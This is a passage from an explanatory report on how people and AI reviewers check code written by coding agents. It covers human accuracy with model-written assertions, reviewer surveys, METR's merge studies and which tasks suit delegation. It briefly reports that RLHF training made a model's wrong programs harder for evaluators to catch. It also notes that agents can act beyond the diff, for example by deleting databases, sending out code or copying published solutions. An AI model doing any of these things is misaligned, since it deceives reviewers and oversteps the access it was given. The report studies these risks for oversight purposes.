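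Three models with 13 to 15 billion parameters scored lower on correctness as the researchers steered them more strongly. The researchers measured correctness as the chance that a model picked the correct program from four options. At the strengths they recommend, the loss was 0.28% to 0.95%. They did not run the code that the steered models wrote, so the result shows that steering slightly weakened the models' judgement of code, not that readable programs fail more often.

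The paper also includes a theorem about the loss. In its simplest form it is:

*P* ≤ *P*₀ / (*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀) × (1 + *d*))

*P*₀ is the model's chance of picking the correct program without steering, and *P* is its chance with steering. The disturbance *d* grows with the square of how far steering moves the model's final internal state. If *P*₀ is 80% and *d* is 0.05, *P* is at most 79.2%. This limits how well the steered model can do, although Gao and colleagues present it as a limit on the damage. *P* could be far below 79.2% and still be within the limit, so the small measured losses are better evidence that light steering is fairly safe. The proof also treats the effect of steering on correctness as random noise, so any strong push on a model's internal state might do similar harm, even one unrelated to readability.

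The method's definition of readability is also questionable. In one of the paper's examples, the "good" version of a one-line function adds a comment describing what the line does. Ye and colleagues could well have counted that comment as redundant.

Other studies of code suggest that correctness and readability are mostly independent. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in readability between solutions that passed their tests and those that failed. Kadam cites a study of C# tasks in which the correlation between correctness and structural quality was only 0.075. Among the thirteen current models Kadam tested, the more capable ones also wrote more maintainable code.

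Some methods of improving code can break it. Kadam had models revise their code to fix problems flagged by an analyser. For the two models that were most often correct to begin with, this lowered the share of correct solutions on a standard set of problems by up to 9.94 percentage points. AI judges also rated the revised code lower, so the models had resolved the flagged problems without making the code better. Correctness did not fall on newer contest problems that the models could not have seen in training. Kadam suggests that the older, standard problems exaggerate the loss because the models had probably seen them and had almost no room to improve.

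A general trade-off between readability and correctness in code is therefore an assumption. Researchers have shown only that some ways of pushing a model towards a readability or quality score make it slightly worse at judging code, or make it break working solutions on some tests. Many studies don't check whether correctness suffers. In Kadam's review, nearly three in ten of the techniques that improved their target came with no report of their effect on correctness.

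### Pull request descriptions

Before Ben reads Ana's code, he reads her description of the change. Agents write these descriptions too, and each has a recognisable style. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by five agents. It counted features such as headings, lists, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases, and compared them with the pull requests' outcomes.

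| Agent | Style of description | Merged | Median time to merge or close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | About 2 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists, standard titles | 53.8% | About 9 hours |
| Copilot | Long, with many blocks of code | 43.0% | 13 hours |

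Watanabe and colleagues conclude that more structured descriptions are associated with faster responses and decisions. They warn that the link may not be causal, since Codex's changes were also smaller and may have been simpler or better.

The times in the table are a further reason for doubt, because half of Codex's pull requests were resolved within about a minute, hardly enough time to read a description and check the code. More likely, many developers looked at Codex's work before it became a pull request, then merged it themselves. That would fit Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the developer who started the agent was often the only person who examined the change. If so, Codex's headings had little to do with its merge rate.

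The other agents don't follow the pattern well either. Cursor wrote mostly plain text and came second on both speed and merges. Devin used few headings or lists, yet reviewers who commented on its pull requests did so quickly. Only 22% of all the pull requests received a comment from a human reviewer. Among those, the agent explained very little of the variation in how soon the first comment came.

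The tone of reviewers' comments did not reliably predict whether pull requests were merged. Cursor received the highest share of negative comments despite its high merge rate, and Watanabe and colleagues note that negative comments often concerned presentation. Copilot received the most comments per pull request, mostly neutral, and had the lowest merge rate. Claude Code received the longest and most positive comments.

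The study also assumes that headings and lists make a description readable, without surveying any readers. It counts them per 1,000 characters, so a 200-character description with one heading scores 5, while a 2,000-character description with four headings scores 2. It also compares agents with each other, so it has only five pairs of styles and merge rates. A much better test would compare structured and unstructured descriptions by the same agent, for similar changes in the same project.

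Structure also can't supply missing facts. An agent could describe Ana's change under three headings and state that access ends after the last paid day, which is what she intended but not what her code does. One plain sentence saying where the billing system sets `end_date` would help Ben more, because it would lead him to the line that shows the mistake.

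## How readability changes what human reviewers notice

Clearer code reduces the risk that a reviewer gets lost, but it may make him more likely to stop checking. Suppose a coding agent had written `has_access` as four nested branches, with inputs called `s` and `t`. Ben might not be able to work out what happens on the end date, and might approve the function because he couldn't say what was wrong with it. He might also approve Ana's version, which is easy to follow, because every line made sense. Customers would get their free day in both cases.

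### Unclear code and fluent code

Experimental evidence suggests that unclear code hides defects. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 385 developers would accept revisions that can be applied with one click, like the replacement code that AI reviewers attach to their comments. The experiment varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while the label had no statistically supported effect, according to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The result fits OpenAI's work on maths solutions, in which people judged answers less accurately as the text became harder to read.

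The evidence that fluent code hides defects is weaker and comes mostly from practitioners' opinions. In the posts that Agarwal and colleagues collected, one developer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another described senior engineers approving idiomatic code that contained subtle bugs. The researchers propose that polished code passes review faster because people examine it less closely, and that reviewers who distrust AI code can offset this by reading more slowly.

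A direct test would put the same defect into polished and rough versions of the same code and count how many reviewers found it in each. The experiments below test parts of this idea instead, such as whether people can recognise a plausible mistake and whether an explanation makes them overconfident.

### Judging a model's assertions

An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that people review a few assertions about what a program should do instead of the program itself. This would save a lot of reading, if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

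Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, could judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants saw a series of short functions, which they could assume were correct, each with a description and an assertion. They decided whether the assertion correctly described the function's behaviour and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The researchers had one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of the 26 functions.

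One function returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion, with clearer variable names, was:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second
                         and result.count(x) == 1])
```

This assertion is incorrect, although it seems to cover everything. It looks for items in both lists, sorts them, and checks that each appears once, but it counts repeats in the result and not in the first list. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was incorrect, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was correct.

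That was the largest gap for any function, but there was also a wide gap overall:

| Assertion shown | Share judged correctly | Average time when right | Average time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect | 49.0% | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

Programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so their approval was worth little. Suppose a model's assertions are correct 90% of the time and reviewers accept them at these rates. About 93% of the accepted assertions would be correct, only three percentage points more than with no review at all. About 83% of the assertions they rejected would also be correct. (People who knew that most of the assertions were correct might behave differently.)

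Programmers' average confidence was close to 4 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Experience, skill in Python and use of language models did not predict accuracy either. So a team could not have found its bad judgements by asking people how sure they were, or prevented them by choosing more experienced reviewers.

The times suggest that people tended to accept incorrect assertions quickly and needed longer to recognize that they were wrong. The experiment doesn't show that making everyone spend 26 seconds more would help, since the slower programmers may have slowed down because they had already noticed something odd.

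The researchers preregistered only their predictions about comments. They noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions during the analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated, although the gap is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also did not hold for every function. For one that matches parentheses, 82% recognised the incorrect assertion but only 18% recognised the correct one.

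### What comments did to accuracy and confidence

Kaufman and Murali predicted that a plain-language comment would help people judge an assertion. Each participant judged some assertions with a comment and some without. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others overstated it, understated it or did both. Even the exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy, though people took about 20 seconds longer when they had one.

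Comments that left something out were the harmful ones. Programmers who saw them judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment, but their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments (*p* = 0.037), and the researchers did not correct for testing several kinds of comment. The evidence for the rise in confidence compared with no comment was stronger (*p* = 0.005).

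Here the experiment comes closest to showing that fluent text hides defects. An incomplete comment is easy to read, and everything in it may be true. If an assertion about Ana's function checked both the payment and the date, the comment "checks that the customer has paid" would be accurate but incomplete. A reader could come away thinking he understood the date comparison when he had hardly looked at it. AI-written descriptions of whole pull requests also have to leave things out, but the experiment covered only single assertions about short functions.

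Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. Participants often compared the assertion with the description one condition at a time. They had usually tried an example that broke an assertion before deciding it was wrong, but most did this to confirm a suspicion they already had. In 12 of the 50 judgements, they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong, and those 12 judgements included 7 of the 11 mistakes.

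### Understanding code that a model wrote

A reviewer's familiarity with the code also affects what she notices. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well 35 students, academics and professional developers found faults in code they had written, code they had produced with a model, and code they had never seen.

Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with the help of a chat model, Qwen3-32B. For a third task, they read only the description. Participants did not know that a test of understanding would follow, so they had no reason to memorise their code. The experimenter then inserted four faults into each method the participant had produced and five into the third task's method, which the participant had not seen. Faults included changing a number by one or swapping a plus for a minus.

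| Code | Faults found | Time per fault, adjusted | Found faults that people said they noticed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 59.3% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 34.3% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | – |

The adjusted times allow for differences between tasks and participants. Finding a fault in unseen code took about 2.7 times as long as in one's own code. (One sentence in the paper has these two the wrong way round.)

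A sample this small can still establish a large difference because every participant worked under all three conditions. Participants spent 52% less time per fault on code they had produced with a model than on code they had not seen before, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 62%. Writing the code by hand instead cut the time by a further 22%, but this difference is much less certain. The interval runs from about 1% to 38% and the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043), so the true effect could be substantial or too small to matter.

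The sample is too small to say much about which developers lose most. Among these participants, each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per fault, and higher self-rated coding skill with less time, but a few unusual participants could produce these patterns. The methods were also short and fresh in people's minds, so the experiment cannot show how well someone understands a large system that an AI agent wrote months earlier.

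Participants took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds to write a method with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. After writing with the model, they spent only 30 seconds longer searching for faults but missed 20% of them, compared with 11.5% after writing without it. Those who had copied more of the model's code into their solution also tended to be slower at finding faults in it.

Thirty-three participants gave usable ratings of how well they understood each method, on a five-point scale. Of these, 18 rated their understanding of both methods equally, 12 rated the handwritten one higher and 3 the model-written one. Participants found faults about 20% faster for each additional point in their rating. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of how well they understand a piece of code, even though the programmers in the assertion experiment could not tell which of their individual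 judgements were wrong.

In a team that uses coding agents, a colleague who opens a pull request for the first time is reading unseen code. The developer who set the agent to work probably knows the code better than that colleague but less well than a real author would. Her understanding matters because, for many agent-written changes, she is the only reviewer. She may know less about the code than the participants here did. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with a coding agent did much worse at answering questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

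### What reviewers accept as proof

If code can look right and be wrong, reviewers need a reason besides its appearance to approve it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each answered the same questions twice, first about changes by people and then about changes written mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 64.9% initially trusted the AI-written changes less.

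| Respondents' answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly because of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
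| Blocks the change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves with a note about the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for explanations. The answers about tests are compatible, since a reviewer can use tests to investigate a change without treating a pass as proof. Respondents noted that an agent's tests can be superficial. If an agent misinterpreted `end_date` as the last paid day, it could write a test that expects access on that date, and the test would pass despite the bug.

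Respondents also wanted someone to answer for the change. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of them when AI had written the code and for 14.6% when a person had. In both cases, about 13% chose a named maintenance owner as one of the most useful things to have before a review. Naming an owner doesn't show that anyone has understood the code, and more respondents chose a statement from the submitter that she could explain and maintain the change (33.9% for AI-written changes and 16.3% for human-written ones).

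It is sensible to ask reviewers for their own reasoning, but that reasoning is not especially reliable. The programmers in the assertion experiment also had to reason through cases, and they accepted half of the incorrect assertions with no loss of confidence. Reviewers who replace tests with their own reasoning may become more confident on weaker evidence. Those who work out the expected results themselves and then run the tests get the benefit of both.

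The survey records what people say they do, and the fixed order of the questions may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation once it had passed automated checks. They were less willing when AI had written the change, for all eight types of change. The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. The study treats these gaps as upper bounds because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation.

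Experiments give less support to the idea that people review code differently because an AI wrote it. Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of a label on which code developers accepted. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants rated four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. Each author was randomly described as a junior or principal engineer who had or had not used AI. The author's seniority biased the ratings, but disclosing AI use did not.

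*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an older laboratory study, from 2024, that did find an effect. Its 28 participants were unreliable at recognising machine-written code without help. Rahman and colleagues add that disclosure increased some kinds of checking and improved the participants' repairs. Participants in this study fixed code, while those in the others rated or accepted it, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The results suggest that a team shouldn't count on an "AI-generated" label to make reviewers careful, especially when nearly every change has one.

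### Training on approval and help from a critic

Two 2024 studies examined how training a model affects people's ability to judge its code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people approve of. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Training made the model no better at solving programming problems, but the rate at which evaluators accepted its incorrect programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

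After training, the model's incorrect programs were less readable and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but training had rewarded whatever made its errors harder to spot. This is evidence that unclear code is dangerous, and it shows that a high approval rate can be a poor target for training a coding model.

OpenAI tried to help the evaluators instead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize ChatGPT's code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticism to that of human reviewers in 63% of cases. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

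More recent studies have tested current models and human readers separately. Shen and colleagues measured how many wrong changes Claude 5.5 models accepted, but no person worked alongside them. The assertion experiment tested people on text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the comprehension experiment used a fairly small model with its reasoning mode switched off. These studies therefore don't show whether approval training makes current models' mistakes harder to see, or how much a current AI reviewer would improve on a person working alone. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the mistakes left for reviewers could be fewer but harder to spot.

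### Whether a clean AI review makes people read less

Overreliance means checking less carefully than one should because an AI has already checked. If the AI reviewer posts "no issues found" on Ana's pull request, Ben may reasonably spend less time on spelling and unused variables. He is overrelying on it if he also stops asking what `end_date` means, since the AI reviewer may have lacked that information too.

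*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) comes closest to testing this. In a controlled experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. Those given an automated review focused on the code it flagged and looked less for problems elsewhere. They found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident.

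This behavioural evidence shows that an AI review can direct a person's attention, but not that people missed serious defects they would otherwise have found. The AI reviews contained findings, so the experiment didn't test what people do after a clean one. They might search more widely or just approve the code.

Records from real projects also show what reviewers did, but not why. Silent approvals rose at the company that doubled its output, and Yu and colleagues found a similar trend among individual reviewers. Overreliance could explain both trends, but so could reviewers sensibly adjusting to better code. Neither record shows whether anyone had relied on an AI review.

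Most other evidence is self-reported. At Microsoft, 46% of surveyed developers said they worried at least half the time that their review was insufficient after relying on AI. They may be reading too little, or they may be careful reviewers who notice the temptation to do so. Developers who rely on the AI completely might not report any worry.

Self-reports can also differ from observed behaviour. Ten of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they had checked the model's code only superficially. However, the screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how participants checked handwritten and model-written code, at least in visible activities such as running the tests. They may have read the model's code less closely before running it, which a recording would not reveal. They evidently did not test it more to make up for knowing it less well.

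A better experiment would give reviewers changes with known serious defects and randomly attach an AI review that reports no problems to half of them. It would record how long people read, which files they opened and how many defects they found. It would also include changes that the AI had reviewed correctly, to test whether reviewers can tell when to rely on it.

### Output that makes checking easier

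An agent can make a reviewer's work easier by giving her things she can check against an independent source. The evidence for this is uneven, and some of it shows only what reviewers want.

Stating assumptions is the improvement that takes the least effort. If the agent writes "this assumes that `end_date` is the last paid day", Ben can see that the assumption is false before he reads the function. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents chose a clear statement of intent and constraints more often than any other option; 70.3% chose it for human-written changes and 47.7% for AI-written ones. But the survey measured preference, and the exact comments in the assertion experiment did not improve anyone's judgement. Those comments only restated a line the reader could already see, whereas a useful assumption adds a fact from elsewhere. The best support comes from a test on a model,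 in which Claude Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many old bugs when researchers told it the rule the code had broken. People may benefit in the same way, but they would have to know that the stated rule was true.

Tests tied to particular claims have somewhat better evidence. The pull request might claim that access ends on the first unpaid day, and next to the claim link to this test:

```python
ends_today = Subscription(paid=True, end_date=today)
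assert not has_access(ends_today, today)
```

Ben can compare the claim with the test, and the test with what he knows about billing, without first understanding the rest of the change. In the assertion experiment, programmers had about twice the odds of judging an assertion correctly if it checked a value's type or contained an arithmetic equality. They did worse with "if this, then that" conditions, although that result was borderline. In the interviews, Kaufman and Murali found that assertions tended to be easier when people could compare them with the description piece by piece. These findings were exploratory, and some assertions may have been easier only because they were about easier functions.

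Linux kernel maintainers had less work when they were given a program that triggered the reported bug. A passing test is weaker evidence than a program that visibly fails, because the author may have made the same mistake in the test as in the code. The reviewer still has to check where the test's expected answer came from. An agent could help by linking the test to the source of that answer, such as a billing rule or a customer's request.

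Developers have long been advised to keep changes small. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested this advice in a controlled experiment with 28 developers. Some reviewed one large mixed change, while others reviewed the same work split into coherent parts. Those who reviewed the split version reported fewer false positives and looked up more of the surrounding code, but they did not find more defects or understand the purpose of the change any better. Splitting therefore has a measured benefit, but a smaller one than its popularity suggests. The experiment also predates AI agents that can produce many small changes within hours.

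Seven participants in the comprehension experiment said they had started asking models for smaller portions of code at a time because they understood generated code less well. The experiment did not compare small requests with large ones. Participants who copied less of the model's code found faults faster, which is consistent with smaller requests helping, but they may have been more engaged to begin with.

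For AI-written changes, 35.6% of respondents also chose a record of which parts an agent wrote and which parts a person edited. With this record, Ben could ask Ana about the lines she had changed and concentrate on those she had not. The experiments on labels suggest that it may not make him read more carefully, and it doesn't show whether the code is right. The record is more useful if it also lists what Ana checked herself. A note like "I looked up `end_date` in `billing.py`" would help Ben more than "I ran the tests", because he would know which line to open.

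## Which software tasks can be delegated under this kind of review

A team can safely hand a task to a coding agent if it will catch the agent's serious errors before they do harm, or can easily undo them afterwards. These tasks make up the team's safe scope. Two teams with the same agent can have very different safe scopes if one has thorough tests and a quick way to withdraw a bad release and the other has neither.

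### Conditions for safe delegation

A reviewer can't catch an error without knowing what the code should do, so a delegated task needs a clear specification. This can be a written rule, a published standard or an older version of the program.

The team also needs a check other than reading. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they read, and AI reviewers have also passed many wrong changes. Tests, comparisons with an older version and trials with a few users can reveal errors that reviewers miss when reading the code. But an agent's test can repeat the agent's misunderstanding, and tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one specific change.

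A team can undo an error with little effort only if the change is reversible and the error's reach is limited. A change is reversible if the team can put things back as they were, which is easy for the text on a web page and impossible for a sent email. Reach is the number of people, records and other programs an error can affect before somebody stops it.

How soon people stop an error depends partly on whom it harms. Suppose 1,000 subscriptions end each month and a day's access is worth 50 cents. Ana's mistake gives away up to $500 of access a month, and it could go on for years because customers don't complain about a free day. If she had cut people off a day early instead, the harm to each customer would have been greater, but complaints would have arrived within hours.

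Finally, someone has to understand the code, because a person has to notice that the renewal figures look odd, decide whether to withdraw the change, and repair it. Without that understanding, she will be slow at all three.

A task doesn't need to meet all five conditions equally well. A prototype with no users needs hardly any tests because its errors do almost no harm. Errors in a function that calculates tax may be hard to correct once the bills have gone out, but the team can check the function thoroughly beforehand if the tax office publishes worked examples. Tasks are unsuitable for agents when the checks are weak and the errors are hard to undo.

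### How many defects get past two reviewers

Some assumed numbers show why review alone may not make a task safe. Suppose a batch of changes contains 10 serious defects. A careful human reviewer catches a share *h* of them, and an AI reviewer catches a share *a*. If their detections are independent, the number left is:

remaining defects = 10 × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)

| Review | *h* | *a* | Serious defects left |
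|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human alone | 40% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Careful human and AI reviewer | 40% | 60% | 2.4 |
| Human who skims, and AI reviewer | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |
| Human who skims, and AI reviewer that does worse on model-written code | 20% | 40% | 4.8 |
| The weaker AI reviewer alone | 0% | 40% | 6.0 |

A human who skims because they rely too much on the AI reviewer lets through 0.8 more defects, and the weaker AI reviewer lets through another 1.6. OpenAI found that its reviewer had lower recall on code written by Codex, but the size of the drop in the table is invented. Even so, the skimming human and the weaker AI reviewer together leave fewer defects than the careful human alone, and this benefit disappears only if the human catches no defects at all.

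That comparison assumes the same number of changes. If agents let the team submit twice as many with the same rate of defects, there will be 20 serious defects to start with and 9.6 will reach the product, which is more than before the team added the reviewer.

The figure of 2.4 remaining defects assumes that the AI reviewer and the careful human detect defects independently. If the AI caught everything the human would have caught, the pair would leave 4. People and models probably overlap somewhat, since both find obvious mistakes more easily than obscure ones.

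Making errors easy to undo can prevent more lasting harm than adding another reviewer. If the team can easily undo nine out of ten of the errors that get through, only about 0.5 of the 4.8 remaining defects will do lasting harm. To get the same result from review, the team would need a third reviewer who caught 90% of what the other two had missed. In Gushchin's test on kernel bugs that people had missed, Sashiko caught 53%.

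### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Apart from reading the code, the most common way to check it is to run tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice studied whether code that passes tests would also be accepted into a project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the tests that the original developers had written for each task, and its code passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). The researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that could be merged without changes.

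Four of the 15 had passed the original tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. Two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, and one didn't implement the core of the task correctly. The researchers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had averaged on the tasks. METR calls its repair estimates very rough.

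The sample was tiny, and METR's own staff judged the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects that scores each solution by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

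The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates still averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

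Reviewers rejected some solutions for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, but it also favored them because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Tests that wrongly reject correct code would make the agents' scores too low, but they can't explain why maintainers rejected code that had passed.

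The reasons for rejection matter more for delegation than the overall gap does. A wordy function that ignores the project's conventions makes later work slower, but it won't lock customers out. Solutions that broke other code or failed to solve the problem are the serious cases, and they show that passing a test isn't enough to justify merging without another check. The human versions of these changes were small, averaging about 17 lines, so size can't be the main reason the agents did badly.

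### Four tasks

The table applies the conditions to four common tasks. Each task also needs a person who understands the result, though for a library update that person may only need to know what the program uses the library for.

| Task | Specification | Check other than reading | Undoing an error | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency update | Everything should work as before | Existing tests and a security scan | Restore the old version | Every part that uses the library |
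| Port that preserves behaviour | The old program | Run both versions on the same inputs | Return to the old program | The whole program |
| New feature | Somebody has to write one | New tests and a trial with users | Switch the feature off | A few users at first |
| Change to authentication | Rules for who may do what | Tests that the wrong people can't get in | Restore the code, but not stolen data | Possibly every account |

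A **dependency update** installs a newer version of an outside library that the program uses. The diff may contain only a changed version number, so neither Ben nor an AI reviewer can learn much by reading it. The team has to rely mainly on tests, and if something breaks, it can usually return to the old version. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) would automatically merge any update that passes its tests and a security scan and has a clean list of changes.

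That is reasonable for most updates. The exception is a release containing malicious code added by an attacker, which can pass every test while it copies passwords. Restoring the old version would not undo the theft. Scanners are best at recognising attacks that have already been reported, so waiting a few days before installing a non-urgent update is an easy precaution.

An agent can do much of the work of porting a program because the old version's behavior shows what the new one should do, as it did when Sumner translated Bun. Nineteen regressions still got past Bun's tests, so a team should be ready to switch back to the old version. Switching back becomes difficult once the new version has saved data in a format the old one can't read.

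**New feature.** A new feature has no older version to compare with, so somebody has to decide what it should do. Misunderstandings like Ana's can start here. A team can release the feature to its own employees first and keep a switch that turns it off. With these safeguards, an agent can write most of the code if someone who knows the product writes the specification and tries the result. If the feature charges cards or deletes records, turning it off prevents further harm but doesn't undo what it has already done.

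**Authentication.** An agent can draft a change to authentication code and write tests for it, but a person who knows the system should work out independently who will gain access before approving it. An error that locks everybody out, as the one-line change at Anthropic would have done, is obvious at once and easy to reverse, but one that lets the wrong person in may go unreported. Tests can miss it too, because they cover only the attacks that someone thought of, and attackers look for others.

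Reviewers draw similar distinctions. The table shows the share of respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* who said they were likely or very likely to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed automated checks.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Refactor that claims to preserve behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
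| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Authentication or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Willingness depended far more on the type of change than on whether a human or an AI wrote it. For AI-written changes, it was 68 percentage points lower for security-sensitive code than for cleanup. The largest gap between human and AI authors was 33 points, for refactors.

The reluctance about refactors makes sense if a reviewer has only the agent's report that the program's behavior hasn't changed, because ordinary tests rarely cover everything a program does. But a team can get better evidence more easily for refactors than for other changes, by running the old and new code on the same inputs and comparing the results.

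### What the diff leaves out

A diff shows the code an agent submitted but not what else the agent did while working. An agent could delete a test database or send part of the codebase to an outside service, and then submit ten correct lines of code.

In several runs of METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the original developer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs, but a reviewer who saw only the diff might have credited the agent with the solution.

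Longer tasks are harder to review, because an agent that works for hours can take many actions that leave no trace in the diff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is about models that work on such tasks. To delegate long tasks safely, a team has to restrict what the agent can access and log its commands. Even a one-line fix is risky if the agent needs access to the customer database to make it.

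### Whether a person must review every change

StrongDM, the company that forbids human review, builds security software. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a process in which agents write code from specifications and scenarios and test it until it meets them. The best argument for the ban on human review is that people review code slowly and unreliably, so their time is better spent stating what the software should do and testing whether it does it.

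*Software Factory paradigm*, an unsigned page of notes, reports that StrongDM keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase so that agents can't write code that merely fits them. The company also tests against agent-built imitations of outside services such as Slack. Hiding the scenarios is a sensible precaution, but if an agent misunderstands how Slack behaves, both the imitation and the product could contain the same mistake.

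The direct evidence is mostly StrongDM's own account. Willison saw a demonstration, which can show that the process produces working software but not how many security holes remain. A study by He and colleagues provides some indirect support, since the company they studied did not undo a larger share of its changes as human review declined, although people there still reviewed most changes.

StrongDM's approach is also expensive. McCarthy's benchmark is for a team to spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. If a developer costs $100 an hour, that would pay for ten hours of work, though the tokens cover writing the code as well as checking it.

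Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach reverses how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not prepared for this. The objection would hold even if the code were good. If a security flaw in StrongDM's product exposed a customer's data, the company would have to explain a failure caused by code that perhaps nobody there had read.

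According to Newman and colleagues, Debian and OWASP require human review because of security and the need for human responsibility. METR's comparison partly supports their position, because the maintainers found faults in code that had passed its tests. Human review also helps people keep up with the product. One Microsoft developer said review was his main way of understanding what was happening in the product, so he was reluctant to let his review agent run unattended.

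Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't guarantee that the approver understands it, because people can comply without reading much. An interviewee at Microsoft complained that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said that many colleagues approve changes as a formality.

Many projects require some human involvement, but less than Debian does. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, 118 of which had an AI policy. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement, which can mean less than reviewing every change.

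Triage by risk is a compromise between these positions. Danjou suggests merging routine updates automatically, spot-checking refactors whose tests pass, and saving careful review for changes that alter behaviour, affect shared parts of the program or are hard to reverse. He argues that reviewers' time is limited and that reviewing every change equally carefully wastes it. At his company, Mergify, the number of pull requests per engineer per day rose from 1.3 in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026. This is evidence of pressure on reviewers, but not that triage is safe. Mergify also has a commercial interest in triage because it sells software that automates merging.

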